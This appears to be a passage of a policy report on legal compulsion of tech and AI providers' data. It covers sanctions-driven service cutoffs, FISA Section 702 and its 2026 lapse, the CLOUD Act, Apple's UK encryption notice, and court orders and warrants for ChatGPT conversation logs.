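The sanctions also face a challenge in an American court. *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026) reports that its publisher, Human Rights Watch, and three other organisations sued in August, a week before the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's president, Tomoko Akane.

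### Nayara Energy's week without Microsoft

European sanctions can have the same effect on a company outside Europe. On 18 July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of it. Nayara has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity. Within days, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, which said the suspension restricted access to its own data and tools.

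India had imposed no such sanctions, and Nayara was buying the services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary. In a statement quoted by S&P Global, Nayara blamed "Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the EU's rules. Those rules bind European companies and any business done at least partly in the EU. They would have covered the contract if Microsoft delivered part of the service through Europe, but probably did not apply if the contract was purely Indian.

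Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to resume service. WorldECR (2025) reports that the court issued notice of the case on 28 July and that Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. The court then closed the case without deciding whether the EU's sanctions had required the suspension, but allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred. Microsoft said it was still discussing "service continuity" with the EU, according to IANS's *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025).

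Nayara had meanwhile turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider. Nayara also cut output at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The software suspension may have done little damage by comparison.

Iranian programmers had waited eighteen months for GitHub to restore their accounts, but Nayara got its services back in just over a week because it could sue a local Microsoft company in a local court.

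### A company's own decision: Unit 8200

Microsoft withdrew services from part of Israel's military in September 2025, although no sanctions required it to. On 6 August, *The Guardian* had reported that Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. According to Amnesty International, the system collected and analysed millions of civilian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank.

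Microsoft opened a review and found evidence that supported the report. It relied on its own business records and did not read the unit's files. On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled services, including cloud storage and AI, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer," he wrote.

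Press reports gave the unit seven weeks' warning. It seems to have moved the calls out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to *Guardian* reporting excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. According to Lawfare, Israeli military officials told local media that they had backed up the data and that the cut-off did no operational damage. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the early move makes their claim plausible.

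American sanctions on the unit would have bound Amazon and every other American cloud company. Microsoft could refuse only its own services, and it kept supplying the Israeli defence ministry with other products, including some for security and military purposes.

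## Compelled access to cloud data: Section 702, Microsoft's Irish server and Apple's UK order

Microsoft chose to stop serving an Israeli intelligence unit, but it has much less choice when a government with power over it demands a customer's files. In the United States, intelligence agencies and criminal investigators make such demands under separate laws. In Britain, a minister can also order a company to keep its systems readable. Legislators wrote these laws with email and cloud storage in mind, but the laws probably also cover stored prompts.

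### Section 702 step by step

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a judge's approval for each target. Judges approve the rules for collection, and the agencies choose the targets themselves. The older parts of FISA require the government to show a judge probable cause to believe that a target is a foreign power or its agent. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008, after the Bush administration had begun collecting communications without warrants and then struggled to fit the practice into existing law.

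The process starts each year when the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, eleven federal judges who work mostly in secret. The certification describes the kinds of intelligence the government wants and includes rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what it collects. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the court has approved certifications on foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, drug trafficking. The court rejected the first version of the drug trafficking certification in February 2025 because the rules did not protect Americans well enough, then approved an amended version seven weeks later.

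An analyst can then choose a target. The person must be a foreigner, reasonably believed to be abroad, who is likely to have or share intelligence of an approved kind. A civil servant in a foreign energy ministry could qualify without doing anything wrong. The analyst writes down the reasons and enters a selector, usually an email address or phone number. Justice Department lawyers review the choices later.

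Next, the government sends a directive to a provider that serves the target. By law, the provider must give "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection and keep the collection secret. The provider then supplies the communications to and from the selector. The public learned of this arrangement, called PRISM, in June 2013, when newspapers published slides leaked by Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor. The slides named nine services, among them Microsoft, Google and Apple. The NSA also collects from the carriers that run the internet's main cables, but according to a 2011 court opinion, PRISM accounted for about nine-tenths of the more than 250 million internet communications collected each year under Section 702.

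The agencies store this material and search it later. If a target in Karachi writes to a cousin in Ohio, the agencies get both sides of the exchange, and an analyst may then search the database for the cousin's name. No judge reviews the search beforehand, but it must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. At the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), a supervisor or lawyer must also approve the search in advance, and the Justice Department must audit it within 180 days.

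ODNI estimates that Section 702 surveillance had 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before. The parts of FISA that require an individual court order covered 606 targets. The Section 702 figure understates how many people the programme affects, because one target can be a whole organisation and people who wrote to a target aren't counted.

### The FBI's searches and the programme's value

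The FBI's record is the strongest argument for tighter rules. A court opinion released in 2023 led to reports that the FBI had made some 278,000 improper searches. Agents had looked up people arrested at racial justice protests and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, without good reason to expect the searches to turn up foreign intelligence.

The FBI's count of searches for Americans has since fallen from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). ODNI attributes the drop to technical controls, new policies and agents' caution about the stricter rules that Congress passed in 2024. But a smaller number of searches can still include improper ones, and the count depends on what the FBI regards as a search. In 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general described a filtering tool that had let staff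 pull up particular people's messages without recording a search. Supporters and critics "can't even agree on what the numbers show", according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*.

The government says that more than 60 per cent of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, relies on Section 702. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that losing Section 702 would "significantly impair U.S. security", in a statement reproduced in *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), from the Senate Republican Leader's office. The 60 per cent figure is good evidence that analysts use the material constantly, but it does not measure how much of the brief they could have written from other sources. Outsiders cannot check this because the brief is secret.

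It also has little bearing on the main dispute, over searching for Americans in material the government already holds. In 2023 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, judged the programme as a whole valuable but found few cases in which the FBI's searches for Americans had added something unique. Requiring a warrant for those searches would leave the collection intact.

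### What happened when the law came up for renewal

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. That month, House Republican leaders failed to pass either a five-year renewal or the 18-month one that President Trump wanted, so Congress extended the law to 30 April, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that would increase penalties for abuse and newly require the FBI to justify searches in writing, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The next day, however, both chambers passed only a six-week extension.

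Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and loyalist, as acting director of national intelligence (DNI). Democratic support for renewal collapsed, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Some Republicans were uneasy too. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said, "We don't need a weaponized DNI" (McDaniel, 2026). The last attempts at an extension failed on 11 June, and the law lapsed the following night for the first time since 2008.

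Collection continued anyway, because the court had approved a new one-year certification in March and the 2008 law keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that they run until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that a provider can still challenge a directive before the surveillance court, but that the court can order it to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. The court decided much the same question in 2008, after a predecessor of Section 702 had expired during a dispute with Yahoo. Papers unsealed in 2014 showed that the government had asked for fines of $250,000 a day.

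If Congress does not act before March, the agencies will generally need a court order, based on probable cause, for each target whose data they collect from a provider in the United States. They could hardly obtain 350,000 such orders. In June, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap.

In November, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before a new, Democratic-controlled Congress took office. More than 25 civil society groups objected to restoring the law without a separate debate. By 18 November, the negotiators on the defence bill had not decided whether to include it. The warrant requirement that reformers want would protect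 only Americans, not foreign users.

### Whether an AI company counts as a provider

The government can send a directive only to an "electronic communication service provider". Before 2024 the term covered phone carriers, email and messaging services, companies offering computer storage or processing to the public, and other communication providers with access to people's messages. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that an unnamed company, reportedly a data centre, fell outside the definition, and an appeals court agreed the next year.

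Congress responded in April 2024 by expanding the definition to include any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists exceptions including homes, hotels and restaurants. Read literally, the new wording could cover an office landlord or a firm that repairs routers. The Biden administration's Justice Department promised to apply it only to the type of company in the court case, but that promise does not bind later administrations. A Senate bill introduced in the current Congress would narrow the definition again.

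A company that offers a hosted model to the public probably fell under the old definition already, because it receives text over the internet and processes it on its own computers, which closely matches "storage or processing services". The 2024 wording matters more for companies further from the user, such as a data centre operator that rents out chips or a contractor that runs a model for a single client rather than the public.

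No public court ruling has settled how Section 702 applies to AI companies, but the leading ones expect demands under FISA. Anthropic tells users that the government can use FISA to request the content of their data, and OpenAI reports FISA requests separately from ordinary ones. Because FISA contains several powers, neither statement shows that the company has received a Section 702 directive.

A directive could get around a zero-retention contract because it also covers future messages. Once the government has named an account, the provider sends new material as it arrives. The government could argue that copying each prompt while the model works on it is "assistance necessary" for the collection. It is not publicly known whether the surveillance court would accept this argument.

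API traffic is harder to target, because the account belongs to a business. If a bank's assistant runs on Claude, the agencies could follow one of its customers only by getting the bank's records or by collecting everything from the bank's account and picking out that customer's questions. Collecting everything would be much more intrusive, and the agencies would have to justify treating the bank itself as a target.

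### Microsoft's Irish server

Police powers raised the separate question of whether a warrant from an American judge covers data stored abroad. In December 2013, a judge in New York issued a warrant for an email account in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft kept each customer's email near the country the customer had given when signing up, and this customer's messages were in Dublin. It handed over the account records it held in the United States but refused to produce the messages. It argued that an American warrant could not authorise a search in Ireland and that the police could ask the Irish authorities for help under a treaty. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the messages from within the United States, so no search would take place abroad.

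Microsoft lost in the trial court and accepted a finding of contempt so that it could appeal. In July 2016 a federal appeals court ruled in its favour. The Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant, did not mention data abroad. The judges concluded that the law's main purpose was to protect privacy and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, where the messages were stored.

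Under the ruling, a criminal in Chicago could put his email beyond the reach of a warrant by claiming to live in Ireland, because Microsoft did not check where its customers lived. Google's systems moved files between countries automatically, so sometimes nobody could tell which foreign government to ask for them. Several judges outside New York declined to follow the appeals court and ordered Google to produce data stored abroad.

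The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress settled the question a month later by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act). Under the act, a provider must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether it stores the data inside or outside the United States. The government obtained a new warrant under the act, and the Supreme Court dropped the case.

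American judges have long used the same phrase to decide which documents a company must produce in a lawsuit. A company generally controls a document if it has a legal right to obtain it, and some courts also count the practical ability to do so. When an American company's German subsidiary runs a data centre in Frankfurt, the parent usually controls the files there because it can instruct the subsidiary. The act can also apply to a European company that does enough business in the United States to fall under an American court's jurisdiction.

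In June 2025, a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without French agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened. OpenAI could not give that guarantee for the prompts it stores in Europe either, because it still controls them.

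Customers can limit what a provider is able to disclose by encrypting their files and holding the only keys. The CLOUD Act does not require a provider to be able to decrypt data, so an American cloud company served with a warrant could hand over only the encrypted files. This works well for backups but less well for a hosted model, which ordinarily needs the prompt in unencrypted form.

### How a provider can object

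A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow a warrant, for example because it covers too much. The CLOUD Act also lets a provider object within 14 days if disclosure would break another country's law. This applies only if the customer is neither American nor a US resident, and the other country has an agreement with the US under the act. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. The EU began negotiating one in 2019.

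For a customer in a country without an agreement, the provider has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which judges weigh a foreign government's interests against those of their own government. American judges have often ordered companies to produce documents despite foreign laws against it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an American court order is not sufficient reason to send personal data out of Europe. A provider that loses in an American court may therefore have to choose between contempt there and a fine in Europe.

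In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) commits to disclosing user data only in emergencies or under valid legal process "consistent with international human rights laws, principles, and norms". This commitment gives its lawyers a reason to contest a dubious demand from a foreign police force, but it would do little against an American court order, which OpenAI must obey once its appeals run out.

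### What European courts have done about Section 702

European judges cannot stop an American company from obeying a directive, so they have restricted what data European businesses may send it. EU law lets businesses transfer personal data freely to another country only if the European Commission finds that the country protects data about as well as the EU does. After Snowden's leaks, an Austrian law student, Max Schrems, complained that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the NSA could read it. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the agreement that had allowed such transfers.

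The Commission negotiated a replacement, and the court struck that down too in July 2020. It found that Section 702 did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to enforce their rights. Companies could still use standard contracts approved by the Commission, but had to check whether American surveillance law would undermine the protections in them. Most kept transferring data, and in May 2023 the Irish data regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for doing so under such contracts.

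In October 2022, President Biden tried to meet the court's objections with an order that required surveillance to be proportionate. It also let people in approved countries complain to an official in ODNI and then to a new review body. The complainant never learns whether the agencies collected anything, only that the reviewers either found no violation or ordered a remedy. On this basis the Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the case, appealed.

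His appeal has some force, because the arrangement depends on a presidential order and on American watchdogs that a president can weaken. In January 2025, Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The General Court had judged the arrangement mainly on the facts of 2023. However, according to ODNI, the board reported in September 2025 that the intelligence agencies had brought their policies into line with Biden's order.

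A third defeat for the Commission could make it unlawful for a Munich hospital to send patients' questions to an American AI company, but the company would still have to answer a directive about questions it had already received. The main effect would be indirect and commercial, since American providers would have to lobby Washington for change or lose European customers.

### Apple's notices from the British government

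Apple's dispute in Britain concerns data that Apple deliberately made itself unable to read. Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and photos, so it can decrypt and hand over this data in response to a warrant. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys on their own devices, and Apple stores only files it cannot decrypt.

Section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the means of complying with later warrants. The notice alone does not allow anyone to read a particular person's files. A judicial commissioner, who has held high judicial office, must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission.

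In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple such a notice. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that it required access to data stored by users worldwide, including those who used Advanced Data Protection. *The Washington Post* revealed the notice in February. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain, saying it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would. The withdrawal left British users' backups open to ordinary warrants, which gave the Home Office much of what it wanted in Britain, but did not satisfy its demand for access to the data of customers in other countries.

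The Home Office argues that it needs evidence about terrorists and serious criminals, and that a warrant is worthless if nobody can decrypt the files. Apple and most security researchers answer that a second way in would also attract hackers and hostile governments. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into US phone companies and reached systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. Wiretap systems differ from cloud backups, but the breach supports Apple and the researchers because it shows that spies look for access built for the police.

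Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025 in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025). The rights groups Liberty and Privacy International soon brought their own claim.

The British government changed its position under American pressure. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. In September the Home Office issued a second notice covering only British users, according to *Financial Times* reporting summarised in Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*. In October the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances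 had changed. Apple filed a new claim in July 2026.

Throughout this time the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. In February 2026 Britain's information commissioner upheld its right to give that answer to a member of the public. According to a letter to the tribunal published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), the Home Office had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but forbidden the company to discuss details with Congress.

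On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that Apple and the government could publicly confirm that Apple had received a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). It found that the government had not shown that confirmation would harm national security. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the judges' finding that ministers, senior officials or advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice. The judges also noted that anyone could find out whether Apple had received one by asking Google's chatbot.

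The content of the notice remains secret, and the tribunal will decide later how much to publish. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple has five grounds of challenge, two of which the tribunal can hear entirely in public. One concerns whether the power extends to interception outside Britain, and the other whether the government can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers.

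The second question also matters to AI companies. Providers that can already read prompts have no encryption for such a notice to undo. But OpenAI has offered business customers a design in which only the customer holds the keys to stored prompts. If the Home Office wins, it could try to stop a provider from introducing such a design in Britain, or require a version that still lets the provider read the prompts. No AI company has announced receiving a notice, but the law would forbid it from doing so.

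### How the powers compare

| | Section 702 directive | US warrant for data stored abroad | UK technical capability notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial approval | Yearly approval of categories and rules, not of each target | A judge approves each warrant on probable cause | A judicial commissioner approves the notice; reading someone's data needs a separate warrant |
| Secrecy | Classified | Often sealed at first; a judge can forbid the provider to tell the user | The provider needs the government's permission to reveal it |
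| Notice to the user | Only if the government uses the material against them in a legal case | The provider may tell the user unless a judge forbids it | None |
| Room to refuse | Challenge before a secret court | Ask a judge to cancel or narrow it, then appeal | Ask the home secretary for a review, or complain to the tribunal |

The warrant offers the best protection in every row of the table. Its advantage over Section 702 is greatest for foreigners, because a judge must find probable cause before the police can read a German suspect's email, while an NSA analyst can select the same account without that finding.

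Notice to the user also determines who can go to court. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by Amnesty International and others because they could not prove that the government was likely to collect their communications. Criminal defendants who receive notice are better placed to bring a challenge, but in 2025 the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it meant to use certain kinds of FISA information. Everyone else depends on the provider, which knows about the order but may have little to gain from a long lawsuit. Microsoft fought for more than four years over one drug suspect's email, partly to keep foreign customers' trust. Liberty and Privacy International could bring their claim against the Home Office only because someone had leaked the notice to Apple to a newspaper.

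## Chatbot records in court orders and police warrants

The largest known court-ordered disclosure of chatbot conversations went to newspapers and authors suing over copyright. American police have obtained far fewer conversations, but their requests are rising quickly. Courts are applying rules written for email, phone records and paper files to both kinds of case.

### The New York Times orders

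*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on the paper's articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. A federal court in New York later combined the case with similar ones. The news publishers wanted ChatGPT's past answers as evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some of them, partly because users had asked it to.

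In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep all its chat logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said it would do either. *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) then required it to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user or a privacy law called for deletion.

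The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most API customers. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero-retention contracts as exceptions. The order therefore stopped ordinary users, but not large organisations, from deleting their chats.

Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The order also preserved the chats of everyone who had deleted them for another reason, though his inference may be true of a few users.

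OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under a settlement of the issue in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, so a chat that an American deleted in June 2025 may still exist. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites, most of them small news sites. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored data.

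The publishers received a different set of conversations, a sample of 20 million that the two sides had agreed on from the tens of billions OpenAI keeps. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. After removing identifying details, OpenAI offered to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. OpenAI (2025) told the court that, by the publishers' account, at most 0.006 per cent of the sample, or about 1,200 conversations, was potentially relevant.

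On 5 January 2026, Stein ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), he called users' privacy interests "sincere" but considered three safeguards sufficient: the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who could see the logs. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) reports that he also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls because users had voluntarily disclosed them to OpenAI. Even with names removed, however, a conversation that mentions someone's job, town and illness may still identify them.

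In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million anonymous conversations. They dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

OpenAI has since used the sample in its own defense, telling the court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This supports its earlier complaint that almost none of the chats contained copying. But OpenAI needed the chats without copying to show that copying was rare. The court had yet to rule in early November on whether the training was lawful, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

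### Chats in criminal cases

In October 2025, a court in Maine unsealed the first publicly known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data (Brewster, 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data*). Undercover agents from Homeland Security Investigations had been talking to the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web. He mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared two of his prompts, with all or part of the answers.

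The agents used those exchanges to ask for the account behind them. According to *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), the warrant sought names, addresses, payment data and the user's other conversations, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet. The two prompts were harmless and unrelated to the crime. The agents also seem to have identified the man from personal details he had told them, so the warrant is better evidence that police can get such data than that they needed it.

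In the Palisades fire case, prosecutors used chats as evidence of motive. They accused Jonathan Rinderknecht of starting a fire above Los Angeles on 1 January 2025 that smouldered underground for six days and then flared up, killing 12 people. They relied mainly on security cameras, phone location and his calls to the emergency services, but they also showed jurors a ChatGPT prompt from six months earlier (Ding and Weber, *Prosecutors paint Palisades Fire suspect as a premeditated arsonist in opening statements*, 2026). He had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for pictures of a burning city and sworn at it when it called the scenes too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026).

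MCAC's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (2026) summarises an agent's testimony that, shortly after investigators served a search warrant, Rinderknecht also asked ChatGPT how to delete all his video messages from iCloud. This question is stronger evidence than the pictures, since many people imagine disasters without causing one, but neither shows who lit the fire. His lawyers said he had gone up the hill to watch fireworks and that other people had set some off nearby.

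The trial ended in a mistrial on 26 June 2026, with ten of the twelve jurors favouring acquittal. The judge set a retrial for 19 October, according to *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty* (Ding and Weber, 2026).

The FBI has also used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Pfefferkorn (2026) notes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the warrant remains sealed, so its legal basis is unknown.

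### What the companies report

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests every six months. "Content" means prompts, answers and uploaded files. "Non-content" means names, email addresses, payment details and similar account records. Each cell shows the number of requests received, followed by the number that led the company to disclose data.

| | Content | Non-content | Emergency |
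|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 / 10 | 57 / 43 | 1 / 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 / 62 | 224 / 146 | 10 / 1 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 / – | 620 / – | 28 / – |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 / 2 | 20 / 7 | 0 / 0 |

Requests to OpenAI rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months, which is still few for a company with hundreds of millions of weekly users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts. The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, which reports the number of requests but not the number of disclosures.

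Google and Microsoft publish totals for the whole company, which do not separate chatbot records from email or stored files.

OpenAI's figures do not show which countries or agencies requested data, what crimes they were investigating or how many conversations they received. One request can cover a single chat or several years of chats. Both OpenAI and Anthropic report national security demands only as ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024, after a one-year delay.

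OpenAI's counts of government requests also exclude civil lawsuits, such as the copyright case involving 20 million conversations, because the company handles subpoenas from private litigants through a separate process. The counts do not include chats that police find on a seized phone or records that police get from a business that built its own chatbot on a hosted model.

### What each kind of legal process can obtain

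The Stored Communications Act, which was also behind the warrant for Microsoft's emails in Dublin, sets different standards for different records. Providers apply it to AI accounts roughly as follows:

| Legal process | What the government must show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation; usually no judge | Name, address, payment details, login times and IP addresses |
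| Court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal investigation | Other account records, but no content |
| Search warrant | Probable cause, accepted by a judge | Prompts, answers and uploaded files |
| Preservation request | No evidence | Nothing yet; the provider keeps existing records for 90 days, renewable once |
| Emergency request | A danger of death or serious injury | Whatever the provider agrees to disclose |

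As written, the act lets police obtain some stored messages without a warrant. In 2010, however, a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires one for email, and large providers have since required warrants for content nationwide. OpenAI requires one for prompts and answers. It also promises to tell users before it discloses their data, except when the law forbids it or in exceptional circumstances such as an emergency.

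No court has squarely decided whether the act covers AI companies. Pfefferkorn argues that it does, because courts have long treated the text people type into search engines and web forms as the content of electronic communications, even though only a computer receives it, and a prompt is much the same. The Maine warrant also cited the act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have reused a template for email. If the act did not apply, users would depend on the Constitution and company policy for protection. xAI's policy is looser than OpenAI's and requires only "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

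Nearly four-fifths of the requests OpenAI received in the first half of 2026 were for non-content data, such as a user's name, which may be all an official needs to find a critic. The EFF, a digital rights group, reports that the Department of Homeland Security has sent technology companies subpoenas to identify people who criticised the government or documented immigration raids. When a few of these users challenged their subpoenas in court, the department withdrew them before a judge could rule. Going to court protects only users who learn of the subpoena in time and can find a lawyer.

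### Chatrie and information held by companies

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires a warrant for a search, but under the third-party doctrine, people usually lose that protection for information they give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. If courts applied it without exception, it would also remove constitutional protection from every prompt sent to a company's chatbot.

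The court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location from his phone companies without a warrant. The court ruled that this was a search, because the records revealed so much about his life and nobody can realistically avoid creating them.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the court went further. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant, which covers every phone in a given area at a given time. Google searched its users' location histories and gave police anonymous data on 19 phones near the bank. The police narrowed the list in two further steps and obtained three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

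The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location history. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the police had still conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The ruling applies even to short periods, as the data covered only two hours, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026).

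*Chatrie* makes it much harder to argue that police can read prompts without a warrant. The government can still argue that prompts are more voluntary than location data, because a ChatGPT user types each one deliberately while a phone records its location in the background. But Chatrie had also opted in to location recording, and a few hours of chats can reveal far more than a few hours of movements. Stein's remark about voluntary disclosure is weak support for the government because it came six months before *Chatrie*, in a civil case with no police search.

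Lower courts may still resist the decision. Before it was issued, Pfefferkorn expected years of litigation over how it would apply to AI, because many judges had read *Carpenter* narrowly.

### Naming a person or naming a prompt

Suppose a man dies of a rare poison and the police learn that his business partner bought some. They can ask a judge for the partner's chats, and the judge can weigh the evidence against the partner. If the police have no suspect, they might ask for a list of everyone who asked ChatGPT about the poison in the month before the death. The list could include the killer, but also nurses, novelists and worried parents, and the judge would have no evidence against any of them individually. To produce the list, OpenAI would have to search the chats of all its users.

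A warrant must rest on probable cause and describe specifically what police may search. Critics say a search for everyone who typed certain words fails both tests. Supporters reply that a short list is quite likely to include the offender, and that a provider can withhold names until police have narrowed it. The court did not settle this in *Chatrie*; according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, it left lower courts to decide whether the geofence warrant met the two requirements.

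Courts had already disagreed about similar searches. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that geofence warrants are never constitutional, because they begin by searching millions of people. Colorado's Supreme Court ruled more cautiously in 2023, in a case about a house fire in Denver that killed five people. Police had asked Google who had searched for the address in the 15 days before the fire, which led them to three teenagers. The court assumed that the warrant was defective but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

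In December 2025, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a rape conviction in a case where police had asked Google for anyone who had searched for the victim's name or address. According to the leading opinion, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches because they know that Google collects them. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Chatrie*.

The Maine warrant falls between the two types. It included no name or account, so OpenAI had to search for a prompt. But the agents already had evidence against the person who typed it, and they could supply long, distinctive answers that ChatGPT was very unlikely to have given anyone else. Pfefferkorn therefore considers the warrant properly limited, but warns that a company that can find one account this way could probably find a hundred.

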